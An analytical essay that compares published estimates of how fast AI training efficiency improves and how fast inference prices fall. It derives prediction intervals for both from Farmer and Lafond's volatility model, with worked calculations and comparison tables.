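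Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm, beyond the Transformer itself, have totaled less than 10-fold since 2018, or about 30% a year. He checks this against nanochat, a small open-source model by Andrej Karpathy that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 and training nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. Byrnes suggests that this could break down into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from the learning algorithm, 2.5-fold from fitting the software to the chips and 8-fold from better data. Excluding hardware, the remaining 100-fold gain works out to 1.9 times a year, compared with 1.3 times a year for the learning algorithm alone. The split is his guess, but it shows how much the rate depends on what a forecaster counts as algorithmic.

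In the comments, one reader reasonably doubted that Ho and colleagues' method would make the mistake Byrnes describes, because their data include models trained at different dates with similar compute. If the later models were no better, the fit should find no progress. The reader conceded that the results are very noisy because date and compute rise together so closely. Ho and colleagues' data also can't rule out scale dependence. In their own tests, versions of their formula that let the return to scale differ between designs or change over time predicted held-out losses nearly as well as the preferred version.

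Another commenter listed 15 newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, and put the gain from one of them, an improved training procedure called Muon, at about 2-fold. One of the researchers on that study replied that the study covers only 2012 to 2023 and that they consider the later techniques important. The same commenter noted that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model, used roughly a tenth of the compute of two model families from 2023 to match their score on a common-sense test. Byrnes replied that better training data or better-tuned training settings could explain the gap, and he did not consider the comparison strong evidence either way. Whatever the reason, the efficiency of developers working at about the same time can differ by as much as two years of progress at Ho and colleagues' rate, which adds measurement noise to any record that mixes developers.

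Anson Ho, the lead author of the 8-month estimate, responded to Gundlach and colleagues' study shortly afterwards in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. By Byrnes's account, Ho had some minor criticisms but mostly endorsed the study, including its point about how scale-dependent gains affect his method. He also questioned whether their experiments were large enough.

Byrnes's case is convincing on the narrow question of agreement between the estimates. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 3.5 times a year is close to 3, but its interval of 1.9 to 37 is statistically compatible with almost any figure in the debate. Byrnes's own estimate of 30% a year is less secure because it excludes better data, reasoning and other gains that lower the compute needed for a given capability. Forecasters who want to know how much compute a capability will need should count those gains.

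The table converts every estimate to a yearly gain. Only the interval for MIRI's forecast allows for shocks in the years being forecast.

| Estimate | Held fixed | Years covered | Interval, as yearly gains | What the interval leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown, 1.7× | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | None | Not applicable |
| Ho and colleagues, preprint, 2.7× | Loss on three text collections | 2012–2023 | 1.8× to 6.3× (95%) | Choice of formula, shocks shared by a whole year, scale dependence |
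| Ho and colleagues, NeurIPS version, 3.0× | Loss on three text collections | 2012–2023 | 1.4× to 130× (90%) | Shocks shared by a whole year, the definition of training data |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2.1× | Loss, compared with an LSTM | 2012–2023 | None for the total | Not applicable |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, 6× | Score on a common capability scale | About 2023–2025 | 1× to 50× | Model families outside LLaMA, scale dependence |
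| Whitfill and colleagues, 3.5× | Length of task completed half the time | 2019–2025 | 1.9× to 37× (95%) | Model families other than Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 |
| MIRI, catch-up, 16× to 60× | Score on the Intelligence Index | 2023–2025 | None (the two figures are a median and a weighted average) | Not applicable |
| MIRI, one-year forecast, 20× | Score on the Intelligence Index | 2025–2026 | 2× to 200× (80%) | Any check against past forecasts |
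| Byrnes, core algorithm only, 1.3× | Performance of a Transformer | 2018–2026 | None | Not applicable |
| Anson Ho's 2026 guess, 10× | A given capability | Current rate | 2× to 50× (80%) | Any check against past forecasts |

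## What the inference-price record consists of

Published estimates of how fast inference prices fall range from less than 2-fold to 900-fold a year, an even wider spread than for training efficiency. The estimates differ mainly because researchers price different things, such as a token, an answer or the whole range of models on sale. Prices also depend on chips, profit margins and the length of models' answers, so a forecaster has to separate out those factors to estimate algorithmic efficiency. The record is also short, with about three years of detailed data in the longest of the main studies and two years or less in the others.

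### Building a price series

A researcher builds a fixed-performance price series by picking a benchmark score and tracking the price of the cheapest model that reaches it. In an invented example, model A scores 76% in January at 30 cents a question, model B scores 74% in June at 10 cents, and model C scores 80% in December at 5 cents. With the threshold at 75%, the price stays at 30 cents until December and then falls 6-fold. With the threshold at 74%, it falls 3-fold in June and 2-fold in December. Moving the threshold by one percentage point changes the timing of the decline but not its total size.

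A new model can lower the recorded price but can't raise it, so these series fall in steps. The cost of reaching a fixed score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026).

The price of an answer is the product of four quantities:

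price per answer = tokens per answer × operations per token × hardware cost per operation × markup

The logarithms of the four factors add, so the price's rate of improvement is the sum of their rates. The first two factors, tokens per question and operations per token, belong to algorithmic efficiency. Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, so a model can be cheaper per token and still cost more per question. Operations per token fall when a small model reaches a score that used to need a large one, for instance through distillation. *The Price of Progress* counts distillation as algorithmic progress, although it requires a larger model that already exists.

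*The Price of Progress* uses an estimate that hardware cost per operation falls by about 30% a year, or 0.36 in logarithms. The markup is harder to measure. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm a16z listed open models among the causes of falling prices, because competing companies can host the same model and undercut each other. Sellers also change prices for strategic reasons. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cancelled a scheduled increase and made its $2 rate permanent.

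Some companies sell below cost. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's summary, expected the price curve to be much flatter if it included the companies' losses. Including them would flatten the curve only if the subsidy grew as a share of costs. If a company always charges half its costs, its prices fall as fast as its costs. If it goes from charging twice its costs to charging half of them over two years, its prices fall 4-fold more than its costs, which adds 0.69 a year to the measured rate.

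### Pricing tokens and pricing answers

In March 2025, Epoch AI published *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, which tracks the price per token of matching a milestone model's score on six benchmarks. The price of matching GPT-4 on doctoral-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across all the milestones, prices fell by factors of 9 to 900 per year.

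The fastest price falls had all happened in the most recent year, and Epoch AI was less sure that those would last. Ben Cottier, who co-wrote the study, raised the same doubt in a talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. Annualizing a fall over a short period can also exaggerate it. A price that falls 30-fold in six months has an annualized rate of 900-fold, even if it then stays flat for a year.

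*The Price of Progress* priced the whole benchmark run instead of the token. It multiplied the tokens that each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, which it recovered from archived web pages dated April 2024 to November 2025. For each benchmark it then fitted

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × ln(score/(1 − score)) − g × t

where g is the yearly fall in cost at a fixed score. The main results use only models on the price-performance frontier, meaning that no earlier model had scored higher for less money.

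| Benchmark | Models and prices in the fit | Fall per year | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 53 | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× |
| Practice versions of AIME, a school mathematics contest | 42 | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 13 | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× |

The summary figure of 5 to 10 times a year comes from the first two rows. The interval for software bugs includes zero improvement. The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat each price as independent evidence, even where the same model appears more than once because its price changed.

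All of these rates are near or below the bottom of Epoch AI's 2025 range. *The Price of Progress* gives three reasons: counting tokens captures the longer answers of reasoning models, the data start later and so miss roughly the first year of the market, and each fit includes almost ten times as many models.

### Taking out chips and competition

*The Price of Progress* gets its 3-fold estimate of algorithmic efficiency by subtracting, on a logarithmic scale, the effect of competition, estimated from the prices of open models, and the effect of cheaper hardware.

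| Step, in logarithms per year | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All models on the frontier | 1.67 | 2.46 |
| Extra fall not seen in open models | −0.14 | −0.91 |
| Cheaper hardware | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| What remains | 1.17 | 1.19 |
| What remains, as a yearly gain | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The estimates for the two benchmarks start far apart but end close together. The 90% intervals for the remainder are 1.5 to 6.8 times a year on GPQA Diamond and 1.4 to 7.9 on AIME. Neither interval includes uncertainty in the hardware estimate.

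The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because it depends on the frontier filter. With every open model included, the price on GPQA Diamond fell only 1.2-fold a year, and after the hardware adjustment it rose slightly. *The Price of Progress* argues that many developers build for speed or for other abilities, so their models are poor evidence of the lowest achievable cost. That is plausible, but the filter is also biased. The first models have no predecessors to be compared with, so the filter keeps inefficient early models but removes inefficient later ones. This probably makes the fall look steeper. The study also excluded price increases, on the ground that they mostly came from cheap hosts dropping old models, and this biases the result in the same direction.

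*The Price of Progress* also cites as support a measurement by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, in which energy efficiency improved 3.1-fold with hardware held constant. But that gain came between 2023 and 2025, so the annual improvement is closer to 1.8-fold. A forecaster who needs one figure for algorithmic efficiency in inference can reasonably use 3-fold a year, but the true rate could easily be below 2-fold.

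### Price falls slow as a performance level ages

*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), the full report that Roodman and Bye summarise, estimates the 13-fold yearly fall from five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. For each score, it uses the cheapest combination of model, reasoning setting and limit on answer length that reaches it. Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for games. Coarser evidence suggests a similar average rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to all customers.

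The 13-fold rate is an average over performance levels of different ages. Roodman and Bye found that when a model first reaches a level, the price of that performance falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year. Two years later it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. The quarterly percentage roughly halves, but the improvement rate, measured as the natural log of the annual factor, drops from 4.32 to 1.54, just over a third of its starting value.

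The GPQA Diamond example tracks a performance level that models reached only recently. The price of that level fell 725-fold in just under 18 months, or about 80-fold a year, which is close to the starting rate. Extending that rate for another 18 months would be a serious mistake.

Suppose the improvement rate falls evenly from 4.32 to 1.54 over a level's first two years and then stays there. A forecaster who uses the 13-fold annual average expects prices to fall 169-fold over any two years. The table compares that forecast with the price fall under the slowing rate.

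| Age of the level when the forecast begins | Forecast two-year fall | Two-year fall with a slowing rate | Actual price relative to the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Just reached | 169× | 350× | 0.5 times |
| One year | 169× | 44× | 3.9 times |
| Two years | 169× | 22× | 7.7 times |

The constant rate underestimates the price decline for a new level and greatly overestimates it for an old one. The overestimates would be larger still if the slowdown continues past two years, but the data cover only about three years, so they can't show well whether it does.

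The average also depends on which levels a researcher includes. Under the same assumption, 13-fold a year is the rate for a level about 15 months old. Including more old levels would lower the average, even if no level's price path had changed.

The other studies fit this pattern. In *The Price of Progress*, the price of reaching the highest GPQA Diamond scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Models also reached the higher scores more recently, so this comparison alone can't separate the effect of age from the effect of difficulty. Roodman and Bye's evidence is better on this point because it follows each level over time.

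Competition probably explains part of the slowdown. For GPQA Diamond scores between 40% and 60%, closed-model prices dropped suddenly while open-model prices did not, which *The Price of Progress* takes as a sign of competition. Some of the early speed may also come from the first model to reach a score being unusually large and costly, as Grok 3 was in MIRI's training data. The next model then looks like a huge improvement, but neither this effect nor competition is a gain in algorithms.

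The random walk with drift assumes one average rate of change for the whole series. The rate for a single performance level shifts in a predictable direction as the level ages, so the forecaster should start from the rate for its current age.

### An index of the whole market

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, did not follow the cheapest model. Zhu built a price index of the kind that economists use for computers, from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, and estimated each model's capability from 4,605 benchmark scores. The index comes from a regression:

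log(price per token) = a + β × capability + month effect

β measures how much more buyers pay for a more capable model, and the month effects show how prices change at constant capability. Zhu re-estimated β in rolling 13-month windows to let it change over time.

From January 2025 to July 2026 the index fell by 0.51 a year in logarithms, or 1.7-fold a year, with a 95% interval of 0.11 to 0.89. The average posted price rose by 0.07 a year, but the average capability of the models on sale improved by about one and a half standard deviations over the period. At the estimated β, that improvement lowered the index by 0.58 a year, for a net fall of 0.51.

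An index that follows each model's own price from month to month fell only 0.07 a year. Sellers rarely cut the price of an existing model. Instead, they release a better one at about the same price, and this index misses that gain.

The index fell unevenly. February and September 2025 account for half of the total fall, mostly because of new models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall, changing by +0.05 with an interval of −0.19 to +0.28. Starting the calculation one month later, after the February drop, lowers the rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

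One month of bad data had an even larger effect. Zhu's first version ran to August 2026 and gave 0.73 a year. The August prices came from live web pages and those for every earlier month from archived ones, so almost all the listings changed at once. Zhu then checked the 203 models with prices in both July and August and found a median change of zero. The revised version, from November 2026, therefore stops in July.

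Zhu also tried to price completed tasks, which would be closer to Roodman and Bye's measure. He or she reported a result in the first version but withdrew it in the revision. Artificial Analysis had counted each model's tokens only once, in the summer of 2026, so Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month. All twelve intervals include zero. The data also cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so they neither support nor contradict the 13-fold estimate.

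### Contaminated benchmarks

Contamination happens when a model's training data contain a benchmark's questions or answers, so that the model scores higher than its ability warrants. In a price series at fixed performance, a cheap contaminated model can cross the threshold too early. Newer models are more likely to be contaminated because a public benchmark's questions spread across the web over time, and this makes the price appear to fall faster than it really did. Contamination that affected old and new models equally would have little effect on the rate.

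Zhu tested for this on the ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. The test was usable for nine, and six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, even after Zhu allowed for scores near the maximum. Contamination could cause that, but so could other differences between models from different years. Zhu then re-estimated the index without those six benchmarks, using three ways of handling the error in the capability estimates.

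| How the capability estimates enter | Yearly fall, all ten benchmarks | Yearly fall without the six | Difference, with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random draws that reflect their error (the main method) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Less precise estimates moved towards the average | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Estimates treated as exact | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

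The main method doesn't establish a difference, but the other two show the rate falling by about half. The ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. The distances between models on the scale, relative to their prices, changed more. So did β, which roughly halved when Zhu treated the estimates as exact. Comparing only rankings would therefore miss the problem.

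The slower rate shows how strongly the result depends on the suspect benchmarks, but it doesn't confirm that they are contaminated, because Zhu's own test produced the list. Contamination could matter more in a series that follows a single benchmark, since there are no others to dilute the error.

### Why the estimates disagree

Some researchers do not hold quality fixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Economy models are much better in 2026 than they were in 2023, so these rates describe the change in what a typical buyer in each tier pays, not in the price of a fixed ability.

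| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Fall per year | g | Interval or spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Tokens from a model that reaches a fixed score | 2023–2025 | 9× to 900× | 2.2 to 6.8 | Spread across milestones |
| *The Price of Progress*, main results | A benchmark run at a fixed score | 2024–2025 | 5× to 10× | 1.6 to 2.3 | 2.4× to 26× across two benchmarks (90%) |
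| *The Price of Progress*, without chips and competition | The same, open models only | 2024–2025 | 3× | 1.1 | 1.4× to 7.9× across two benchmarks (90%) |
| Roodman and Bye, average | An answer at a fixed score | 2023–2026 | 13× | 2.56 | 7× to 19× across benchmarks |
| Roodman and Bye, new level | The same | 2023–2026 | 75× | 4.32 | Not applicable |
| Roodman and Bye, two-year-old level | The same | 2023–2026 | 4.7× | 1.55 | Not applicable |
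| Zhu | Tokens, across all models, at constant capability | 2025–2026 | 1.7× | 0.51 | 1.1× to 2.4× (95%) |
| Du, economy tier | Tokens in the tier, quality not fixed | 2020–2026 | 1.9× | 0.63 | Not applicable |

The gap between 0.51 and 2.56 is the hardest to explain. Zhu averages over the whole market and Roodman and Bye look only for the cheapest model, but that difference accounts for little of the gap. In Zhu's data, the lowest token price among models above the median capability of January 2025 fell 0.46 a year, and among models above that month's 75th percentile it fell 0.84.

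Token use is a more likely explanation. Roodman and Bye search over reasoning settings and answer lengths, so they record a saving when a newer model answers correctly with fewer tokens. Token prices don't reflect that saving. In *The Price of Progress*, counting tokens had the opposite effect because reasoning models were new then and used far more tokens than earlier models. The effect may have reversed since, but nobody has published the monthly token counts needed to check.

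The estimated rate also depends heavily on the choice of models. For 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many providers, Zhu estimated a price fall of 1.94 a year in 2025, or 3.07 when the models are weighted by usage. Zhu's rates are close to Roodman and Bye's, but they cover one marketplace and a year with unusually large falls.

The difference between Du and the rest comes from definitions, as does much of the difference between pricing tokens and pricing answers. The SWE-bench Verified interval, Zhu's August revision and the effect of the suspect benchmarks are data problems that more careful measurement could reduce. The 900-fold figure has both causes, since Epoch AI chose to report every milestone separately and some milestones had little history.

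### Which series to use

A forecaster estimating when an existing capability will be cheap enough for everyday use should use the rate for that capability's age in Roodman and Bye's series. A new capability's price could fall more than 30-fold in the first year, but the forecaster should not assume the same rate in the third.

Models of AI progress usually count chips separately from algorithmic efficiency, so for inference the adjusted 3-fold rate from *The Price of Progress* suits them best. Using the 13-fold rate would count cheaper chips twice and treat shrinking profit margins as better algorithms.

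Zhu's index is the right one for statisticians who want to convert spending on AI into a quantity of AI services. Zhu warns against using it as a forecast because two months account for half of the change.

The cost of running the best available model has been rising, and none of these falling series measures it. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the cost of setting a new record on its three benchmarks grew 3-fold to 18-fold a year. If the price at a fixed score falls 10-fold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much computation, the record-setting run costs 10 times more. Holding cost constant removes about half of the progress among frontier models on GPQA Diamond, and much less on the other two benchmarks.

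The philosopher Toby Ord expects this pressure to last because reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards correct answers, improves models mainly by letting them make good use of longer outputs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of any given capability falls fast and that the data behind Ord's argument are limited. Both can be right, since a lab that always wants the best model can face rising bills while a company content with last year's level pays less each month.

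Forecasters have no good cost series for work that takes many steps. A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary pointed out that businesses also pay for failed attempts, software that checks the results and the person who approves them, and expected the total cost to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year. Measuring that total would take repeated records of what finished tasks cost, including human time.

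## Calculating the prediction interval for training and inference

The training and inference records give average rates of improvement, but a prediction interval also requires the yearly volatility (K), which neither record measures well. We can instead estimate K from the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond tested, because those that improved faster also tended to have larger yearly swings. With that estimate, the central forecast is that the compute needed to train a model to a given score falls 23-fold in three years. The 90% prediction interval runs from about 3-fold to 190-fold, or from about 1-fold to 600-fold, depending on how the forecaster extends the link between speed and volatility to AI. For inference prices, the interval is wide after one year and too wide to be much use after two.

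The AI intervals below are original calculations that apply Farmer and Lafond's formula to published rates of AI progress. They do not come from the studies that measured those rates.

### Volatility from the AI records

The training record contains no yearly changes from which to estimate K, because Ho and colleagues fitted constant rates.

Inference prices are easier to date. Epoch AI's 2025 price data list every model that set a new low price for a given score. The longest series starts in November 2021 with GPT-3's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam. A forecaster who records the lowest price so far on the same day each year gets three yearly changes, and the estimate of K depends heavily on the day chosen.

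| Day of the reading | Lowest price per million tokens, 2021 to 2024 | Yearly falls, in logarithms | K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 November | $60, $20, $0.56, $0.07 | 1.10, 3.58, 2.08 | 1.25 |
| 1 December | $60, $20, $0.20, $0.07 | 1.10, 4.61, 1.05 | 2.04 |

Moving the reading by eleven days raises K by more than half, entirely because Llama 2-7B, a small open model, enters the data on 1 December 2023 at $0.20. The average rate is 2.25 on either day because it depends only on the first and last prices.

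Three yearly changes would give a poor estimate of K even without this problem. If the changes are independent and normally distributed, an estimate of 1.25 is compatible, at 90% confidence, with a true K from 0.7 to 5.5. Using Student's t distribution to account for this uncertainty gives very wide prediction intervals. With θ = 0.63, the 90% interval for the price one year ahead runs from 6 times higher to 550 times lower if the estimated K is 1.25, and from 79 times higher to 7,100 times lower if it is 2.04. The expected squared error, divided by the estimated K², is infinite for a record this short.

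Pooling the 20 other series in the data helps less than pooling 20 independent series would, because a single model, Microsoft's Phi-4, sets the final price in nine of them. The series also differ in which years prices fell fastest. In the first year after GPT-4's release in March 2023, the price of matching it on doctoral-level science questions fell 75-fold, and by February 2025 it had fallen only another 4-fold. Over the same two periods, the price of matching it on MMLU fell 2.5-fold and then 83-fold. Most of that difference comes from where GPT-4's scores happened to fall relative to those of cheap models. Claude 3 Haiku, at $0.50, exactly matched GPT-4's 33% on the science questions, but no cheap model reached GPT-4's MMLU score until later.

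### Volatility from the 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond plotted each technology's yearly volatility against its improvement rate (g) and fitted the relationship in two ways:

straight line: K = 0.02 + 0.76 × g

power law: K = 0.51 × g^0.72

The straight line accounts for 87% of the variation in K, and the power law for 73% of the variation in its logarithm. They knew of no prior reason to expect this relationship, but suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

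The choice of formula makes no difference for most of the sample. At the median rate of 0.07, both formulas give a K of 0.07. They give different values only for the fastest technologies, and AI is even faster than those.

| Technology | g | Measured K | K from the straight line | K from the power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
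| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Training a language model | 1.04 | None | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Inference price | 2.56 | Unstable | 1.97 | 1.00 |

Neither formula is clearly better for the five fastest technologies. The power law comes close to the measured volatility of hard disks and transistors but gives barely half that of DNA sequencing. The straight line is almost exact for memory chips and laser diodes but far too high for transistors.

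The ratio of K to g is about 0.5 for transistors and hard disks, about 0.8 for memory chips and laser diodes, and 1.0 for DNA sequencing. If we use a K of 0.52 for AI training, we therefore assume that AI progresses as steadily as transistors and hard disks, the steadiest of the fast technologies. With a K of 0.81, we assume that its progress is about as uneven as that of memory chips. DNA sequencing's ratio would give a K of 1.03.

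Both formulas also require extrapolating beyond the sample. The training rate is about a quarter faster than that of DNA sequencing, the fastest technology in the sample, and the average inference rate is three times as fast. At the training rate, the disagreement between the formulas is a reasonable guide to how uncertain the sample leaves K. At the inference rate, the extrapolation is so long that forecasters should treat even the larger figure as a guess.

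Selection probably explains part of the relationship among the slow technologies. A series entered the sample only if its average improvement was large compared with its yearly swings. For a series with 15 yearly values, the median length, this excluded any K above about 2.8 times g. US corn was excluded because its rate was 0.02 and its volatility was 0.17, five times the volatility the straight line predicts for that rate. Selection matters less for the fast technologies, which were far from the cut-off.

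If a forecaster later measures K directly on an AI record that keeps only the best result so far, the estimate will probably be somewhat low. Such a record can never get worse, so a year of losses appears as no change. If true yearly gains averaged 1.04 with a K of 0.81, counting every loss as zero would lower the measured K to about 0.74. The prices in the 53 series could rise as well as fall, so their volatilities include the years when prices rose. Best-so-far prices at a single score can also make the measured K too high, because they fall in steps, as the GPT-3 series illustrates.

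Another advantage of borrowing K is that the formula with autocorrelation is exact when K is known, and we can use the normal distribution's 1.645 instead of the larger t value. The borrowed K is also uncertain, but calculating the interval with both 0.52 and 0.81 allows for some of that uncertainty.

### The interval for training efficiency

The starting values are a halving time of 8 months (g = 1.04), a record of eleven yearly changes (m = 11), a horizon of three years (τ = 3) and an autocorrelation of 0.63. The central forecast is

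e^(1.04 × 3) = 23

The variance factor is

A* = −1.26 + (1 + 1.145 + 0.397) × (3 + 9/11) = 8.45

A*/(1 + θ²) = 8.45/1.397 = 6.05, and √6.05 = 2.46

With the power law's volatility,

half-width = 1.645 × 0.52 × 2.46 = 2.10

e^2.10 = 8.2

Dividing and multiplying 23 by 8.2 gives a 90% interval from 2.8-fold to about 190-fold. With K = 0.81, the half-width is 3.28 in natural-log units, or a factor of 27. The interval is then 0.9-fold to about 600-fold.

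| Years ahead | Central forecast | 90% interval, K = 0.52 | 90% interval, K = 0.81 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.8× | 1.2× to 6.9× | 0.7× to 11× |
| 2 | 8× | 1.7× to 39× | 0.7× to 93× |
| 3 | 23× | 2.8× to 190× | 0.9× to 600× |
| 5 | 180× | 9× to 3,700× | 1.7× to 20,000× |

A gain below 1 would mean that developers need more compute than before to reach the same score. The best available method can't really get worse in this way, because the old methods still exist, but the model gives a 6% chance of it after three years with K = 0.81 and under 1% with K = 0.52. A forecaster should read a lower end of 0.9 as "no progress" and take the 6% as a sign that a symmetrical random walk fits poorly at the higher volatility.

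Ho and colleagues' record ends in 2023, so a three-year forecast from its last data point reaches only 2026. A forecaster in December 2026 usually wants the gain from now to the end of 2029. The interval for that gain is almost the same as for the three years after 2023, because the gap since 2023 adds no shocks to the later three years. With K = 0.52, the interval for 2026 to 2029 is 2.6-fold to 190-fold. The gain from 2023 to 2029 would need a six-year horizon and a much wider interval.

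Nearly four-fifths of the variance of the three-year forecast error comes from shocks that have not happened yet, and about a quarter comes from misjudging the past rate. The shares add to slightly more than one because the last shock in the record affects both sources of error, in opposite directions. Even an endless record from the same process would narrow the interval only to between 3.5-fold and 150-fold.

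Some forecasters distrust data from before the Transformer and would use only the latest five years. If they kept the same average rate, their interval would be 2.2-fold to 230-fold with K = 0.52 and 0.6-fold to 840-fold with K = 0.81. The shorter record widens the interval only modestly because K is no longer estimated from it.

The same model also gives a confidence interval for the past halving time. With independent shocks, the average of eleven yearly changes would have a standard error of K/√11, or 0.30 × K. Autocorrelation raises it to

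K × √[(10 × 1.63²/1.397 + 1)/121] = 0.41 × K

With K = 0.52, the standard error is 0.21, so the 90% interval for g is 0.69 to 1.39, which corresponds to halving times of 12 months and 6 months. With K = 0.81, the halving times are 17 months and 5 months.

These figures resemble the 5 to 14 months in Ho and colleagues' preprint, but they measure a different kind of error. The preprint's interval reflects the difficulty of separating better algorithms from larger training runs in a particular set of models, while the 6 to 12 months reflects the chance that the field had an unusually good or bad run of years. Forecasts are subject to both kinds of error.

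The error in g and the random-walk error are easy to combine if they are independent. The preprint's 95% interval corresponds to a standard error of roughly 0.27 in g, which becomes 0.82 over three years. With K = 0.52, including this error widens the interval from 2.8–190-fold to 1.9–275-fold. With K = 0.81, the combined interval is 0.7–780-fold. Including the error in g has a noticeable effect, but a smaller one than the choice of K.

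### The interval for inference prices

Roodman's estimate of a 13-fold yearly fall covers the period since 2023, which gives about three yearly changes. The average rate is 2.56 and the power law gives K = 1.0. For one year ahead,

A* = −1.26 + (1 + 0.84 + 0.397) × (1 + 1/3) = 1.72

√(1.72/1.397) = 1.11

half-width = 1.645 × 1.0 × 1.11 = 1.83, a factor of 6.2

The price would therefore fall by between 2-fold and 80-fold, with a central forecast of 13-fold. For two years ahead, the same steps give √(A*/(1 + θ²)) = 2.11 and a half-width of 3.46, which corresponds to a factor of 32. The central forecast is a 169-fold fall, and the interval runs from 5-fold to 5,400-fold.

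An answer that costs $1 today would cost between 1 and 48 cents next year and between 0.02 and 19 cents the year after. The one-year range is of some use to a company deciding whether to build a product around cheap answers, but the two-year range mainly shows that the price will very probably be lower.

With the straight line's K of 1.97, the one-year interval runs from a price nearly three times higher to one 480 times lower. The two-year interval runs from a price five times higher to one 155,000 times lower, which is too wide to be useful as a forecast. The direct estimates of K from the GPT-3 series, 1.25 and 2.04, are closer to the range between the two borrowed values than to anything smaller, so there is no good reason to use a K below 1.0 here.

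Zhu's price index gives a reason to suspect that K is large. In each of the three months when the index moved most, newly released models accounted for the movement, while listings already on sale moved the logarithm of the index by at most 0.002. A process driven by a few releases a year will produce uneven years, although part of that unevenness comes from individual companies' release dates and would average out over a longer period.

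The average rate is also the wrong starting point for many purposes, because prices fall more slowly as a performance level ages. The next table applies the same formula to four inference rates, using the power law for K, which gives the narrower intervals. The records behind the last two rows cover less than two years, so m = 2 is slightly too high for them.

| Starting estimate | Yearly fall | m | K | Fall after one year, 90% | Fall after two years, 90% |
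| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Roodman and Bye, average | 13× | 3 | 1.00 | 2× to 80× | 5× to 5,400× |
| Roodman and Bye, level reached two years ago | 4.7× | 3 | 0.69 | 1.3× to 17× | 2× to 240× |
| *The Price of Progress*, without chips and competition | 3× | 2 | 0.54 | 1.1× to 8× | 1.3× to 64× |
| Zhu, whole market, price per token | 1.7× | 2 | 0.31 | 0.9× to 3× | 0.9× to 9× |

The intervals for slower rates are narrower partly because the borrowed K falls with g. That scaling is reasonable for comparing technologies, but less reliable for comparing measures of the same technology. If new models drive all four series, the shocks behind them may be similar in size, and the narrowest interval would then be too narrow. The row for older levels also assumes that the fall continues at 4.7-fold a year.

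The coarser evidence for the 13-fold rate goes back to November 2021. Accepting it would lengthen the record to about five years, but the two-year prediction interval would only narrow to between 6.5-fold and 4,400-fold.

### What the published ranges imply

A common shortcut is to take the published interval for the halving time and hold each end constant over the forecast. Ho and colleagues give three such intervals, including a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months for their preferred formula in the NeurIPS version.

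| Range | Level | Three-year gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preprint, 5 to 14 months, held constant | 95% | 6× to 147× |
| NeurIPS version, preferred formula, 3.3 to 11.3 months, held constant | 90% | 9× to 1,900× |
| NeurIPS version, many formulas, 2 to 22 months, held constant | 90% | 3× to 260,000× |
| Random walk, g = 1.04, K = 0.52 | 90% | 2.8× to 190× |
| Random walk, g = 1.04, K = 0.81 | 90% | 0.9× to 600× |

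The preprint's range looks similar to the narrower random-walk range, but its lower end of 6 is more than twice as high, even though its stated confidence level is higher. That lower end would mislead a government planning for slow progress or a developer budgeting for it. The NeurIPS range has a lower end close to the random walk's, but its upper end is absurd because it requires a halving every two months for three years, or 18 halvings.

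The upper end is so large because a short halving time means a high rate. Going from 8 months to 2 raises g from 1.04 to 4.16, while going from 8 to 22 lowers it only to 0.38. The interval therefore extends further towards slow progress when stated in months, but further towards fast progress when stated as a gain. Ho and colleagues doubted the fast end, and extrapolating it turns a modest uncertainty about the statistical fit into a forecast that nobody holds.

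Holding a range constant can therefore be too narrow or too wide, depending on which interval the forecaster picks.

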